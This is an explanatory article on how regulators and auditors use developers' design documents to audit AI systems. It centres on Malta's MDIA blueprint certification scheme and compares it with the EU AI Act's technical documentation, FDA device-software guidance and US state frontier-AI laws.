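# Design documents as the reference for auditing AI systems

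## What a design document is and how an audit uses it

In AI regulation, a design document is a developer's description of its AI system, which a regulator or auditor relies on. It covers what the system is for, how it works, what could go wrong with it and where people should not use it. The developer is usually a company. The auditor is an independent person or firm that compares the finished system with the document and reports the findings.

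The document goes by different names. Malta, which adopted rules for certifying AI systems in 2019, calls it a blueprint. The European Union's AI Act calls it technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the developer of a high-risk system must draw it up before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, splits it into several documents in its guidance on device software. These include a requirements specification, which lists what the software will do, and a design specification, which explains how the software will do it.

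Regulators ask for such a document because code alone gives an outsider little to judge by. An engineer can often work out from the code what a program does with a given input, but whether that behaviour is a fault depends on what the developer meant the program to do, for whom and within what limits, and very little of that is in the code. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, describes documentation as a critical input to any evaluation. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that an auditor would need a description of the development process and the model's architecture, the training data and how the developer prepared it, test results, and the design of the controls meant to catch bugs. PwC has a commercial interest in audits, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group,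 asked for several of the same things.

The timing of the document also matters. The FDA wants developers to keep design records current as the engineering proceeds, and warns that records assembled long after the work could raise doubts about whether the developer has its design process under control. If a developer copies the description from finished code, it will match that code no matter what the code does.

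### One document, three uses

*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct account of how a regulator uses the design document. Three of its six authors held posts at the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which runs the Maltese scheme, and two worked at the accounting firm KPMG, so the paper is largely a regulator's explanation of its own method, not a test of it. The paper describes three uses for the blueprint.

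The regulator reads the description to decide whether the system qualifies for certification and to form a first opinion of its quality. Elsewhere, the way a developer describes a product's purpose can also affect how closely the regulator examines it. The FDA asks for its fuller set of software documentation when a flaw would carry a probable risk of death or serious injury. It judges that risk in light of the device's intended use, which it establishes partly from the manufacturer's own statements.

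The auditor checks each sentence of the design document against the code or the running system. In Malta the main technical step is a code review, in which the auditor checks whether the program implements what the developer claimed. Suppose a developer submits a filter for unwanted email and writes that it moves suspect messages to a separate folder, never deletes anything and handles only English text. The auditor looks for the lines that move messages, searches for anything that deletes them, and tries a message in Polish. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, defines auditing as a structured process for judging an entity's past or present behaviour against existing standards, regulations or norms. This kind of audit is unusual because the developer under audit writes a large part of the standard.

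Users receive part of the document as disclosure. The Maltese rules require a minimum set of non-technical statements for people who use the system directly, covering its features, the limits of the developer's efforts to prevent bias, and the accuracy to expect. Most users could not read the code and will never see it, so the value of these statements depends on an auditor having checked them. Ellul and colleagues expect that people who may not know what AI is will trust a certified system because it has stood up to scrutiny.

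These readers want different things from the same text. A claim like "highly accurate on everyday mail" may satisfy a user, but an auditor can't use it because no test result would clearly contradict it. A table of error rates by language and sender type suits the auditor but will put off almost everyone else.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system does what its developer described in the design document, while validation checks that the description is right for the people and the setting the system serves. According to *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's engineering handbook, verification has to show by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation has to show that the product achieves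 its purpose in the environment where people will use it. NASA runs validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions to see whether the product suits its typical users.

In 2014, for example, new regional trains that the French state operator, SNCF, had ordered from Alstom and Bombardier turned out to be a few centimetres too wide for about 1,300 of the country's 8,700 platforms. RTÉ's *New French trains 'too wide' for stations* put the order at 341 trains and the cost of trimming the platforms at €50 million. The fault was in the specification. NPR's *Too Beaucoup* (2014) relayed a report that the network's owner, RFF, had sent SNCF dimensions only for platforms less than 30 years old, although many others were over 50. None of this coverage blames the manufacturers. An inspector who checked the carriages against the order would presumably have passed them all.

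Accounts differ on who made the mistake. The satirical weekly *Le Canard Enchaîné*, which broke the story, accused SNCF's engineers of writing the specification without looking at real stations. According to The Independent's *Mind le gap!*, SNCF blamed the railway's 1997 split into two companies and complained that RFF had never pointed out the older platforms. In both accounts, the error was already in the order when the manufacturers received it, so exposing it required comparing the order with the stations, not just the trains with the order.

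In Spain, the manufacturer did question the order. CAF had a contract for trains on a mountainous line with old, irregular tunnels, and in March 2021 it warned that the dimensions it had received might be wrong (Euronews, 2023). Those dimensions had come from the infrastructure manager through the operator, much as in France.

Mökander, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, writes that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling, not from failures of technical components. The proportions may differ for AI, but if they are similar, an audit that only checks a system against its specification will miss most of what goes wrong. Mökander also quotes a definition of safety auditing in which the auditor compares what a business does both with what it says it does and with what it should do.

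An audit that uses the design document as its reference is mostly verification. The regulator does some validation when it reads the document and asks whether the stated purpose and limits make sense, and the auditor can do more by trying the system with real users. Comparing the document with the code doesn't automatically include either step, and how much a clean match proves is itself debatable.

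People who build machine-learning systems often use "validation" for the stage where they compare trial versions of a model and choose one. The FDA's glossary of AI terms calls that stage "tuning", and the agency generally avoids calling it "validation" because that word has a specific meaning in its regulations.

### What machine learning changes

In a conventional program, somebody wrote the rule that produces each result, so an auditor can find the rule and compare it with the design document. This is harder with machine learning. The developer gathers examples for the system to learn from, called training data, and runs a program that adjusts a set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The result is a model, a mathematical construct that turns an input into a prediction. Most of the system's behaviour depends on the adjusted numbers, which engineers call weights or learned parameters.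 An auditor can learn from the code how the training ran and how the software passes inputs to the model, but the email filter's code may contain no line that tells the computer to treat an offer of cheap medicine as spam.

Ellul and colleagues point out that software with no bugs can still learn the wrong behaviour if the training was insufficient, the data are biased or unbalanced, or the model is too simple for the task. Their example is a program that identifies dog breeds without first checking that the picture shows a dog, and so may assign a breed to a cat. A reviewer reading the code would see it load a picture, run the model and return the most likely breed, which is what the developer described. Ellul and colleagues think static verification, which analyses code without running it, can give some insight into whether the implementation is correct, but not into how the trained system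 will behave. An AI researcher quoted in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) put it more bluntly, saying, "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing."

Another setting between the model and the user is the decision threshold, the score above which the software acts on a prediction. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, explains it with a spam filter whose model gives one message a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, both messages go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the first does. The model and nearly all the code are the same in both cases. Raising the threshold misfiles fewer real messages but lets more spam through, so a design document that describes the model accurately but omits the threshold leaves out what recipients are most likely to notice. According to the lesson, 0.5 is a poor choice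 when misfiling a real message does more harm than letting spam through. Validation has to include weighing those harms, which nobody can do from the code.

Drift is a change in a system's performance after release because the model or the data it receives has changed. Some systems keep learning in use, so the model itself changes. Others are "locked", the FDA glossary's term for systems that return the same output every time for the same input. Locked systems also drift, for instance when a hospital begins to see different patients or record their data differently. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), a review of medical AI, describes such shifts in health data as likely and as a possible threat to a device's performance. A statement of accuracy that was true when the auditor signed off can therefore become false even if nobody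 changes the document or the code.

The auditor of a machine-learning system therefore has to run it as well as read it, by giving the trained model test data, which are examples the developer kept out of the training, and comparing the results with the figures in the document. Ellul and colleagues want this kind of testing alongside tests of the algorithm itself, and they concede that it is only as good as the range of data and situations it covers. If the developer of the email filter claims that it misfiles one real message in a thousand, the auditor can read the code to find the threshold and what happens to a message above it, but has to measure the error rate on a large sample of mail similar to what the filter's users will receive. That rate may be tolerable for a shop's newsletter inbox but unacceptable for a clinic that receives test results by email.

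### Paper compliance

These gaps allow paper compliance, in which a developer meets a rule by producing acceptable documents while the system or practice they describe falls short of the rule's purpose. Paper compliance may involve deceit, but a developer can also sincerely believe everything in a document that nobody has compared with the product.

The best-known precedent comes from military aviation. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, a set of documents explaining why it was safe to fly. In the speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review of the accident, recalls that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the work in 2004–05 and received a large amount of paper that declared the aircraft safe but left out obvious risks. He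 calls the culture behind this "paper safety". The failings he lists include obscure language, an assumption from the outset that the aircraft was safe, too little input from the people who operated it, and audits that looked only at process. The parallel with design documents is not exact, because a safety case argues for a conclusion while a design document describes a thing, but a reviewer of either can spend the whole review on the text without examining the machine.

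Mökander reports a similar worry about safety audits in industry, where box-ticking wastes money and can make accidents more likely by giving people a false sense of security. NTIA, however, suggests that keeping such records makes developers think more about their systems' effects, including discriminatory outputs. If so, requiring documentation could prevent some faults before an audit, and counting only the faults that auditors find would understate its value.

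Both effects are plausible, so a regulator cannot assume that a given scheme will produce one rather than the other. The question is when checking a system against its developer's own description finds real faults. The rule texts show what developers must write and what auditors must check, but not how well they do it. Theory can help establish what a match between document and system could prove even if everyone did the work perfectly. Researchers have also run experiments in which people write, read or check such documents. Field studies have examined published documents and the people who write and audit them. There are also cases in which the system turned out to differ from the document.

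## Malta's certification scheme and its blueprint

Malta's scheme started with blockchain, a way for many computers to keep copies of one shared record that is hard to alter. In July 2018 the Maltese parliament set up the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). The *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (2018) let the authority certify "innovative technology arrangements", which it listed as blockchain-style ledgers and smart contracts (programs that automatically carry out the terms of a deal). The Act did not list AI, but the responsible minister could add to the list on the authority's advice.

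The blueprint dates from the same period. In its draft guidelines for auditors, MDIA (2018) said that when a company sold a new virtual asset, its whitepaper would serve as the blueprint. A whitepaper tells prospective buyers what a project will do, often before much of it exists, so buyers had an interest in having someone independent compare it with the code.

On 3 October 2019 the authority published four consultation drafts extending the scheme to AI, and called the result the world's first national AI certification programme. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) set out the procedure. The other three drafts covered the contents of the blueprint, the vocabulary for describing an AI system, and the objectives of the audit. Ellul and colleagues still linked to the October 2019 files in April 2021, so applicants probably worked from something close to them, though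 details may have changed.

The authority defines AI broadly. The software's logic must be based on data sets, and it must do at least one of four things, such as making predictions for new inputs. Qualifying techniques range from neural networks to much older methods such as expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Developers would have fought over this definition if certification were compulsory, but it is voluntary, so those who don't want a certificate can mostly ignore it.

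### Why certification is voluntary

A developer needs the certificate only if another regulator or a law demands it. Ellul and colleagues argue that the need for regulation depends on what people use a system for, not on whether it contains AI. Their example is software that saves energy by learning when a household sleeps. It will be biased towards that household's habits, which is what the household wants. They also doubt that anyone can draw a firm line between AI and other software, and worry that a rule for all AI would discourage harmless products.

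Their best example is lending, where the US Congress banned discrimination by sex or marital status in 1974 and added race, religion and age two years later. The ban applies whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network makes the credit decision, so a separate rule for AI would only duplicate it. On this view, the regulators of finance, health or transport should decide which activities need a technical audit, and the technology authority should supply it. In Malta, the financial regulator requires the authority's audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

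The lending example shows that discrimination law can work without a definition of AI. It is a weaker argument for leaving audits optional, because a lender can discriminate without knowing it, and a financial regulator can order an audit only if it suspects a problem. Voluntary certification also tends to attract developers who expect to pass, so the certificates reveal little about other developers. Ellul and colleagues concede that the recommendation systems of large social media platforms may look benign and still have strong effects on society, but they don't say who should order audits of those systems.

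### From application to certificate

A developer that wants a certificate for an email filter sends the authority an application form, a business model, the blueprint and the first part of the fee. It also names a technical administrator, who will be able to step in if the system goes wrong. The people who run the company, and anyone who owns more than a quarter of it, fill in questionnaires so that the authority can judge whether they are "fit and proper". The authority then decides, mainly from documents, whether the system would in principle meet the requirements. If it is satisfied, it issues a letter of intent, which may list problems the developer has to fix before certification.

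Next, the developer hires an auditor from the authority's register. Under the MDIA guidelines of 2018, which the authority wrote with blockchain in mind, an auditing firm should have at least two technical experts. The firm and its experts must pass a competence test and an interview, and the firm must carry €1 million of professional insurance. Before a registered auditor can start work, the authority checks that it is competent for this particular system and gives what it calls a green light. The report is due within three months of that.

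The developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The 2018 guidelines partly address this by treating it as a conflict of interest if the auditor has done consultancy, bookkeeping or systems work for the developer in the previous twelve months, or has helped with the application. The authority can also review an auditor's work and strike the auditor off the register after three reprimands. These measures don't remove the auditor's interest in keeping the client for next year's audit.

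The auditor works under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements. The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Much of the work is checking samples. A model report in the 2018 guidelines describes an auditor who inspects 25 requests for access to a system and finds that two have no record of approval because of an outage. The auditor has to report such exceptions even after concluding that the developer met the objective overall. A favourable report can therefore contain known lapses, and a reader who sees only the certificate won't learn of them.

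The developer forwards the report to the authority, which decides whether to certify. The certificate lasts two years and covers only the purposes and features named in it. Under the 2018 Act, certification for one purpose does not count as certification for another, so a company that bought the email filter to screen job applications could not rely on the certificate.

There are two types of audit. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description presents the system fairly and whether its controls are suitably designed, as of a single date. Controls are the procedures and technical measures that keep the system within its commitments, such as a rule that a manager approves every new user account. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period.

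A system that has been running for at least six months goes straight to a Type 2 audit and then has one every year. A newer system, or one not yet running, starts with a Type 1 audit, so it can be certified before there is evidence from real use. A Type 2 audit follows, but the MDIA guidelines are inconsistent about when: it is due six months after launch in the text but within six months of launch in the accompanying table. Ellul and colleagues describe a lighter routine, with further audits only after material changes and at the two-year renewal. The difference between one year and two could matter a good deal for a system that drifts.

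### What the blueprint must cover

The MDIA guidelines divide the blueprint into eight headings, each with typical questions for the developer to answer.

| Heading | What it covers | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Why the developer is creating the system | What social or business need does it address? |
| Qualities | The characteristics it offers users | Which characteristics will allow it to achieve its purposes? |
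| Aspects | The parts that the certificate covers | Where are the boundaries of the certified system? |
| Features | Its distinctive functions | Which algorithms does it use, and how large is the training set? |
| Attributes | Its inherent capabilities | What type of training data does it use, and who checks their quality? |
| Failure modes | How it responds to unexpected inputs and events | Can it detect inaccurate behaviour and stop producing wrong results? |
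| Verification | How the developer substantiates its results | How accurate are the results, and how does the developer test them? |
| Limitations | Its technical and operational restrictions | Does it have built-in limits, for example on scale or performance? |

Several headings overlap. The size of the training set belongs under features, but the type of data in it belongs under attributes, and it is hard to tell qualities from features. The vocabulary comes largely from the 2018 Act, whose drafters were thinking of ledgers and smart contracts. Failure modes and verification, which are not in the Act's lists, are probably the most useful headings to an auditor, because a developer who fills them in properly makes claims that a test could contradict.

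The questions in Malta's guidelines are loose. Developers are asked for the percentage accuracy of the results, and only if they can compute it. A single percentage can hide errors concentrated in one group. An email filter that is right 99% of the time could still misfile a tenth of the messages from one hospital.

According to Ellul and colleagues, the separate Blueprint Guidelines also require the developer to name the AI techniques it uses and explain how it manages their risks, for instance by describing what it has done to keep discriminatory bias out of the data. MDIA's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019) provides a map for describing the system. It follows the data from collection through processing to the "AI engine", which contains the model, and then to the application that people use. Developers may adapt the map, but every blueprint has to cover the data source and the algorithm.

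Much of the scheme works on the principle of "comply or explain". A developer can declare that a legal obligation, or part of Malta's ethical framework for AI, does not apply to its system, but must give reasons in the application. This makes sense when systems differ so much, but the authority has to understand the system well enough to reject a bad excuse. At the first stage, most of what it knows about the system comes from the developer.

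### The traceability register

MDIA's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019) lists 65 objectives for the audit. The first concerns the traceability register, a table linking each function in the blueprint to the code that implements it and the test that confirms it. The developer keeps the register, and the auditor checks it.

To build a register for the email filter, the developer would first split the blueprint into separate functions, such as "moves suspect messages to a separate folder" and "never deletes a message". Beside each function, the developer records where the code implements it, naming the file and routine if the register is to be of much use. The developer then tests that the code does what the blueprint describes. To test that the filter never deletes a message, the developer might run ten thousand messages through it and count them afterward. The developer also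 has to update the register whenever the functions or the blueprint change. An auditor can pick any row, open the code and repeat the test.

This is much better than handing an auditor a long description and a folder of code. It forces the developer to notice unimplemented promises, because their rows have an empty cell. It also gives the auditor somewhere to start when a new version comes out.

However, the register doesn't show functions that are missing from the blueprint, because it maps from the blueprint to the code. If the filter also copies every message to an advertising company and the blueprint doesn't mention it, the register has no row for the copying, and every existing row can still be correct. To find the copying, the auditor would have to go through the code and check which statement in the blueprint each part serves. The objective does not require the developer to map the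 code to the blueprint in this way.

Learned behaviour is the other difficulty, because no line of code implements a promised error rate. In that row, the developer could only point to the file of weights and a test result. Objective 1 refers to testing the code but does not specify how large or varied the test data should be.

Most of the other 64 objectives would suit any company that runs software. Eight concern access to systems and premises, nine concern confidentiality, and six concern personal data. The authority based its original list partly on SOC 2, an American accountants' framework for auditing service companies. A few objectives are specific to AI, including one on documenting the quality and source of data and another on explaining ethical risks. The word "bias" does not appear in any of the 65, but the second objective covers it indirectly by requiring the blueprint to contain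 measures for complying with the ethical framework.

Ellul and colleagues also mention 63 controls, separate from the 65 objectives, for testing whether a system respects principles such as fairness, human autonomy and the prevention of harm. A developer must consider all 63 and justify in the blueprint any they leave out.

### Limits, logs and the power to intervene

Since an auditor cannot predict everything a trained model will do, the scheme adds safeguards that operate while the system is running. The harness is software that checks inputs and outputs against limits declared in the blueprint. When an input or output is outside those limits, the harness triggers the response that the developer described under failure modes. According to the MDIA nomenclature, it can check incoming data for signs of pollution or bias, confirm that users' inputs fall within the expected range, and check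 results before they leave the AI engine.

For the email filter, a harness could hold back messages in languages the model was not trained on. It could also raise an alarm if the filter suddenly sent half a day's mail to the spam folder. It would not detect a single appointment letter in the wrong folder, since moving one message is normal behaviour. Checks on limits generally have this weakness, because they detect outputs that look abnormal and many of a model's mistakes look ordinary. Ellul and colleagues claim only that such checks keep a system within expected bounds whatever it has learned, which is true if somebody has chosen the bounds well.

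A developer can omit the harness if it is unnecessary, unfeasible or undesirable, but must then justify the omission in the blueprint, set out the risks and describe another way to contain them.

The harness reports to the forensic node, a secure log of what the system does. The node stores, in real time, inputs, outputs and any data that might help explain how the system got from one to the other. Under the fourth control objective of the MDIA list, the developer has to host the node in Malta, keep it available around the clock and be able to open it to the authorities on request. For an auditor doing a Type 2 audit, the log may be the most valuable part of the scheme, because it records the system's behaviour in use and wasn't written by the developer for the audit. It doesn't show whether the system's decisions were right, so to find the filter's error rate, somebody would still have to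 read a sample of the logged messages and judge which were spam.

The last safeguard is the technical administrator, a person who registers with the authority and must be in office at all times. MDIA's *Technical Administrator Guidelines* (2018) require the administrator to be able to intervene when the system causes a user a material loss or materially breaches the law, and to tell the authority immediately afterward. Ellul and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps learning in use and begins to discriminate. The administrator must be able to halt it and return to an earlier model, which is possible only if the developer has saved copies. The auditor checks that the administrator has these powers.

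An administrator may be the developer's own employee and, unlike an auditor, does not have to be independent. Such an employee would have to be willing to switch off their employer's product. The authority can also waive the requirement that the administrator be able to intervene, if the developer justifies it. This exception suits blockchain, because a ledger maintained by thousands of strangers may have no off switch. The AI guidelines kept a version of it. If the authority grants the waiver, the certificate must state that the system does not fully meet the requirement, and the developer must disclose this in the terms of service.

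### When the description and the code disagree

The 2018 Act requires a developer to state in plain English the purposes, features, limitations and other matters on the basis of which it invites people to use the system. Unusually, if the underlying code conflicts with this statement, the statement prevails.

The rule made sense for smart contracts, which can move money automatically. Under the Act, a developer can't argue that the code is the agreement and that users accepted whatever it does. If the developer describes the email filter as never deleting messages and the code deletes one, the user can hold the developer to the description. The developer therefore has a reason to find mismatches before anyone else does.

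It is less clear how far this rule applies to AI. The Act refers to a conflict with the underlying code, but a trained model can misbehave even when its code matches the description exactly. Ellul and colleagues read the rule as covering any behaviour after release that contradicts the description, which would include learned behaviour. That reading seems sensible, but it comes from the scheme's designers, not a court. The article also leaves open what compensation a user could claim.

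The rule applies only to what the developer has stated. A vague promise creates much less liability than a firm one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to write "designed to reduce unwanted mail" and leave out the error rate. The authority would have to object to such vague wording when it reads the blueprint.

### Changes to the system and the 2023 framework

A certificate describes an AI system at one point in time, but developers change these systems often. Under the 2019 guidelines, any alteration to software, algorithms, data or training sets that an auditor has given assurance on is a material change, so retraining the email filter on last month's spam is one. The developer must notify the authority within 30 days and include confirmation from an auditor that the previous opinion still stands and from the technical administrator that the earlier declaration does too. But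 the list of changes that need this notification mentions only software, so it is unclear whether a developer who changes only the training data must notify the authority. If Ellul and colleagues are right that every material change calls for a follow-up audit, weekly retraining would be prohibitively expensive.

The MDIA took a different approach in its *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, dated 22 December 2023, which covers digital products generally, with AI as one of five fields. This framework too is voluntary unless another body requires it. A change is now material if it requires revising the blueprint, so the developer can retrain the filter every week as long as everything in the document remains true.

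This definition is easier to comply with, and it makes the blueprint more important than before. It also gives developers a reason to write vague blueprints. If the blueprint states an error rate for each type of sender, a retrained model that does worse on hospital mail makes the blueprint false, so the change counts as material. A blueprint that says only that the filter is "highly accurate" will almost never need revision after retraining. The definition may not cover drift, because the developer has not modified anything.

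The framework has four levels. At level 0, the developer fills in a questionnaire and receives an acknowledgement. Level 1 is a "sandbox", in which a developer improves an immature product over time while an approved technical expert reviews it. The authority had issued guidelines for a sandbox in 2022, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in Malta*. At level 2, an expert reviews the product through interviews and evidence. Levels 1 and 2 both lead to a "mark of credit", valid for two years. Only level 3 involves a systems auditor and reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, and only level 3 leads to a certificate, which is now valid for one year, down from two.

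The authority requires a blueprint from level 1 upwards, and supplies a template along with a sample for a fictional digital health system. It still requires a log that records events almost as they happen and prevents anyone from deleting or changing them. It normally no longer requires a technical administrator, though it can still insist on one. Systems auditors no longer have to do the security testing that the earlier scheme expected of them.

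A developer at level 2 can choose which of five types of control the review will cover: accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy. The authority can object, and at level 3 all five normally apply. These are the traditional concerns of information security. "Integrity" means protecting the correctness of data, not the correctness of a model's predictions. The detailed objectives are in a separate document and may go further, but a mark of credit for "confidentiality and availability" is not by itself evidence that the AI works well.

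The authority warns that a product it recognises may still fail, and that a technical expert's review may carry less weight than a systems auditor's. It also says that recognition under the new framework may not be the same as recognition under the 2018 Act. Users of a product assessed under the new framework may therefore not benefit from the rule that the English description prevails.

### Uptake and the authority's present role

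No figure is readily available for how many AI systems the authority has certified. Ellul and colleagues name no certified systems in their account of the scheme, although they wrote it about eighteen months after the AI guidelines appeared. The authority's current list of services, *Recognitions*, includes the 2023 framework, the sandbox, systems auditors and technical administrators, but has no separate entry for the 2019 AI certification. This is consistent with very low uptake, but the 2023 framework may instead have absorbed the 2019 scheme.

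The audit of the COVID-19 tracing app could have been a useful test, since the app was a public project and many people had reason to care whether it worked as described. Ellul and colleagues report that the audit was compulsory but do not give its findings, and no public report of it seems to exist.

Malta has an unusually complete set of rules for auditing AI against a design document, but there is almost no evidence of how well they work. The scheme as a whole seems to have no published outcome data, so nobody outside the authority can tell how many applicants failed, what faults the auditors found, how often a blueprint was wrong, or whether certified systems later caused fewer problems than uncertified ones.

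Regulations from 2025 expanded the authority's role by making it Malta's main market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act, responsible for policing AI products on the market, according to Chambers' *Malta's AI Act Framework*. The country's data protection commissioner oversees certain high-risk and data-sensitive systems. Developers who never wanted a Maltese certificate may now have to deal with the authority under the Act, which has its own version of the design document.

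## Design documents in European and American rules

Malta requires an independent auditor to compare the blueprint with the code, and few other regulators require this. The European Union's AI Act, the FDA's rules for software in medical devices and three American state laws on the most powerful AI models all require developers to write documents for outsiders to rely on. These rules differ in who reads the documents and whether that reader examines the system.

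The AI Act requires technical documentation for "high-risk" AI systems. Many of these are stand-alone programs for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the law, such as recognising faces, screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The rest are part of products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices and lifts. An ordinary spam filter is not high-risk.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the postponement was published on 24 July and took effect three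 days later, less than a week before the old deadline. No developer of a high-risk system is yet legally required to write the documentation, and there is no record of how well the rules work.

The FDA has much more experience. It has reviewed documents about device software for decades, and by January 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

The state laws are the newest. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is largely similar to the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained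 with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

### What the developer has to write

The minimum contents of the EU's technical documentation are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine points:

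1. A general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version, hardware and instructions for use.
2. How the developer built it: design choices and the reasons for them, architecture, training data, human oversight, planned changes, tests and cybersecurity.
3. How well it performs and how people monitor and control it, including its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes.
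4. Why the chosen performance measures suit this system.
5. The process for managing risks.
6. Changes the developer has made during the system's life.
7. The official technical standards the developer applied, or what it did instead.
8. A copy of the declaration in which the developer states that the system complies with the law.
9. The plan for monitoring performance after sale.

This is more demanding than Malta's list of typical questions. A developer has to give accuracy by group as well as overall, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Under point 2, it also has to state what it designed the system to optimise for. The developer of a program that ranks job applicants might have to admit that the program optimises for resemblance to people the employer hired before, and a reader could challenge that choice without running the program.

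However, Annex IV sets no minimum accuracy. It also does not require anything like Malta's traceability register, so a reader has to ask the developer which part of the software implements a given promise.

Smaller firms can provide the same information on a simplified form, which the European Commission must produce. The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the 2026 amendments extended it to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but are still far from large. Notified bodies, the organisations that EU states designate to assess products before sale, must accept the form. The law still requires all nine points, so how much detail is lost will depend on the form.

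In its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks for documents that are closer to an engineer's own records. Every submission should include a software description, a hazard analysis, the requirements specification, an architecture diagram, test results and a list of known unfixed bugs. For riskier devices, the FDA also wants the design specification and detailed results from tests of individual parts of the software. Makers of other devices keep the design specification in their own files, and the agency can ask for it.

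The FDA expects these records to connect, so that a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to the test that confirms it. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans and must alert a specialist within five minutes. The design specification should explain how the software sends the alert, and a test report should give the times the company measured. Malta's register is similar, but it also points the auditor to the code, whereas the trail an FDA reviewer follows normally ends at the company's report of its own test.

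In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that companies making devices that use AI describe the model and its training, the sources of the data, performance in different groups of patients, and their plans for detecting drift. A final version may differ in detail. FDA guidance, draft or final, is not binding, so a company can try to satisfy the underlying law in some other way, though in practice few would want to depart from what their reviewer expects.

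The state laws instead require a "frontier AI framework", which describes how a company manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. The Illinois statute lists ten topics for it, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights from theft, uses outside evaluators and responds to safety incidents. A company could cover all ten thoroughly without explaining how any particular model works. Because the framework mainly describes procedures, an auditor who relies on it will mostly be auditing the company rather than its models.

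The closest thing to a design document in these laws is the transparency report, which a developer publishes with each new or substantially modified model. In Illinois, the report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, supported languages and types of output. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The report does not have to describe the training data or give error rates. Someone could test whether a model supports a listed language, such as Polish, but the developer can leave out most of what matters about the model's design.

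### Who checks the document

For most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, the developer checks its own documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, developers of AI for critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts follow a procedure called internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body.

*Annex VI* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure in three steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Finally, it verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation.

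The last step compares the document with practice. A careful company could learn a good deal from this, especially if the people making the comparison did not write the document. But the wording refers to the design and development process, which is not quite the same as the finished system. The checker also works for the same company as the writer and probably shares many of the writer's assumptions. If the whole company wrongly believes that its recruitment program ignores applicants' ages, an internal check may well confirm the mistake.

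Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only stand-alone systems whose developers cannot always assess themselves. These developers can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise they must use a notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the government's market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

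A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference in the Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

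Few of these standards are ready. EN 18286, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard went out for comment the same month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists publication for January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip their usual final vote when the consultation on a draft goes well. They described this as an exceptional measure and said they would address consultation comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), so the first versions may contain faults that commenters have already identified.

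The finished quality management standard is not enough to let a biometric developer avoid a notified body, because self-assessment depends on standards for the AI system itself, including its data, accuracy and security. Quality management is a separate duty of the company. Once the remaining standards are in place, fewer biometric systems will need an outside assessment, though better standards should also make self-assessment more rigorous.

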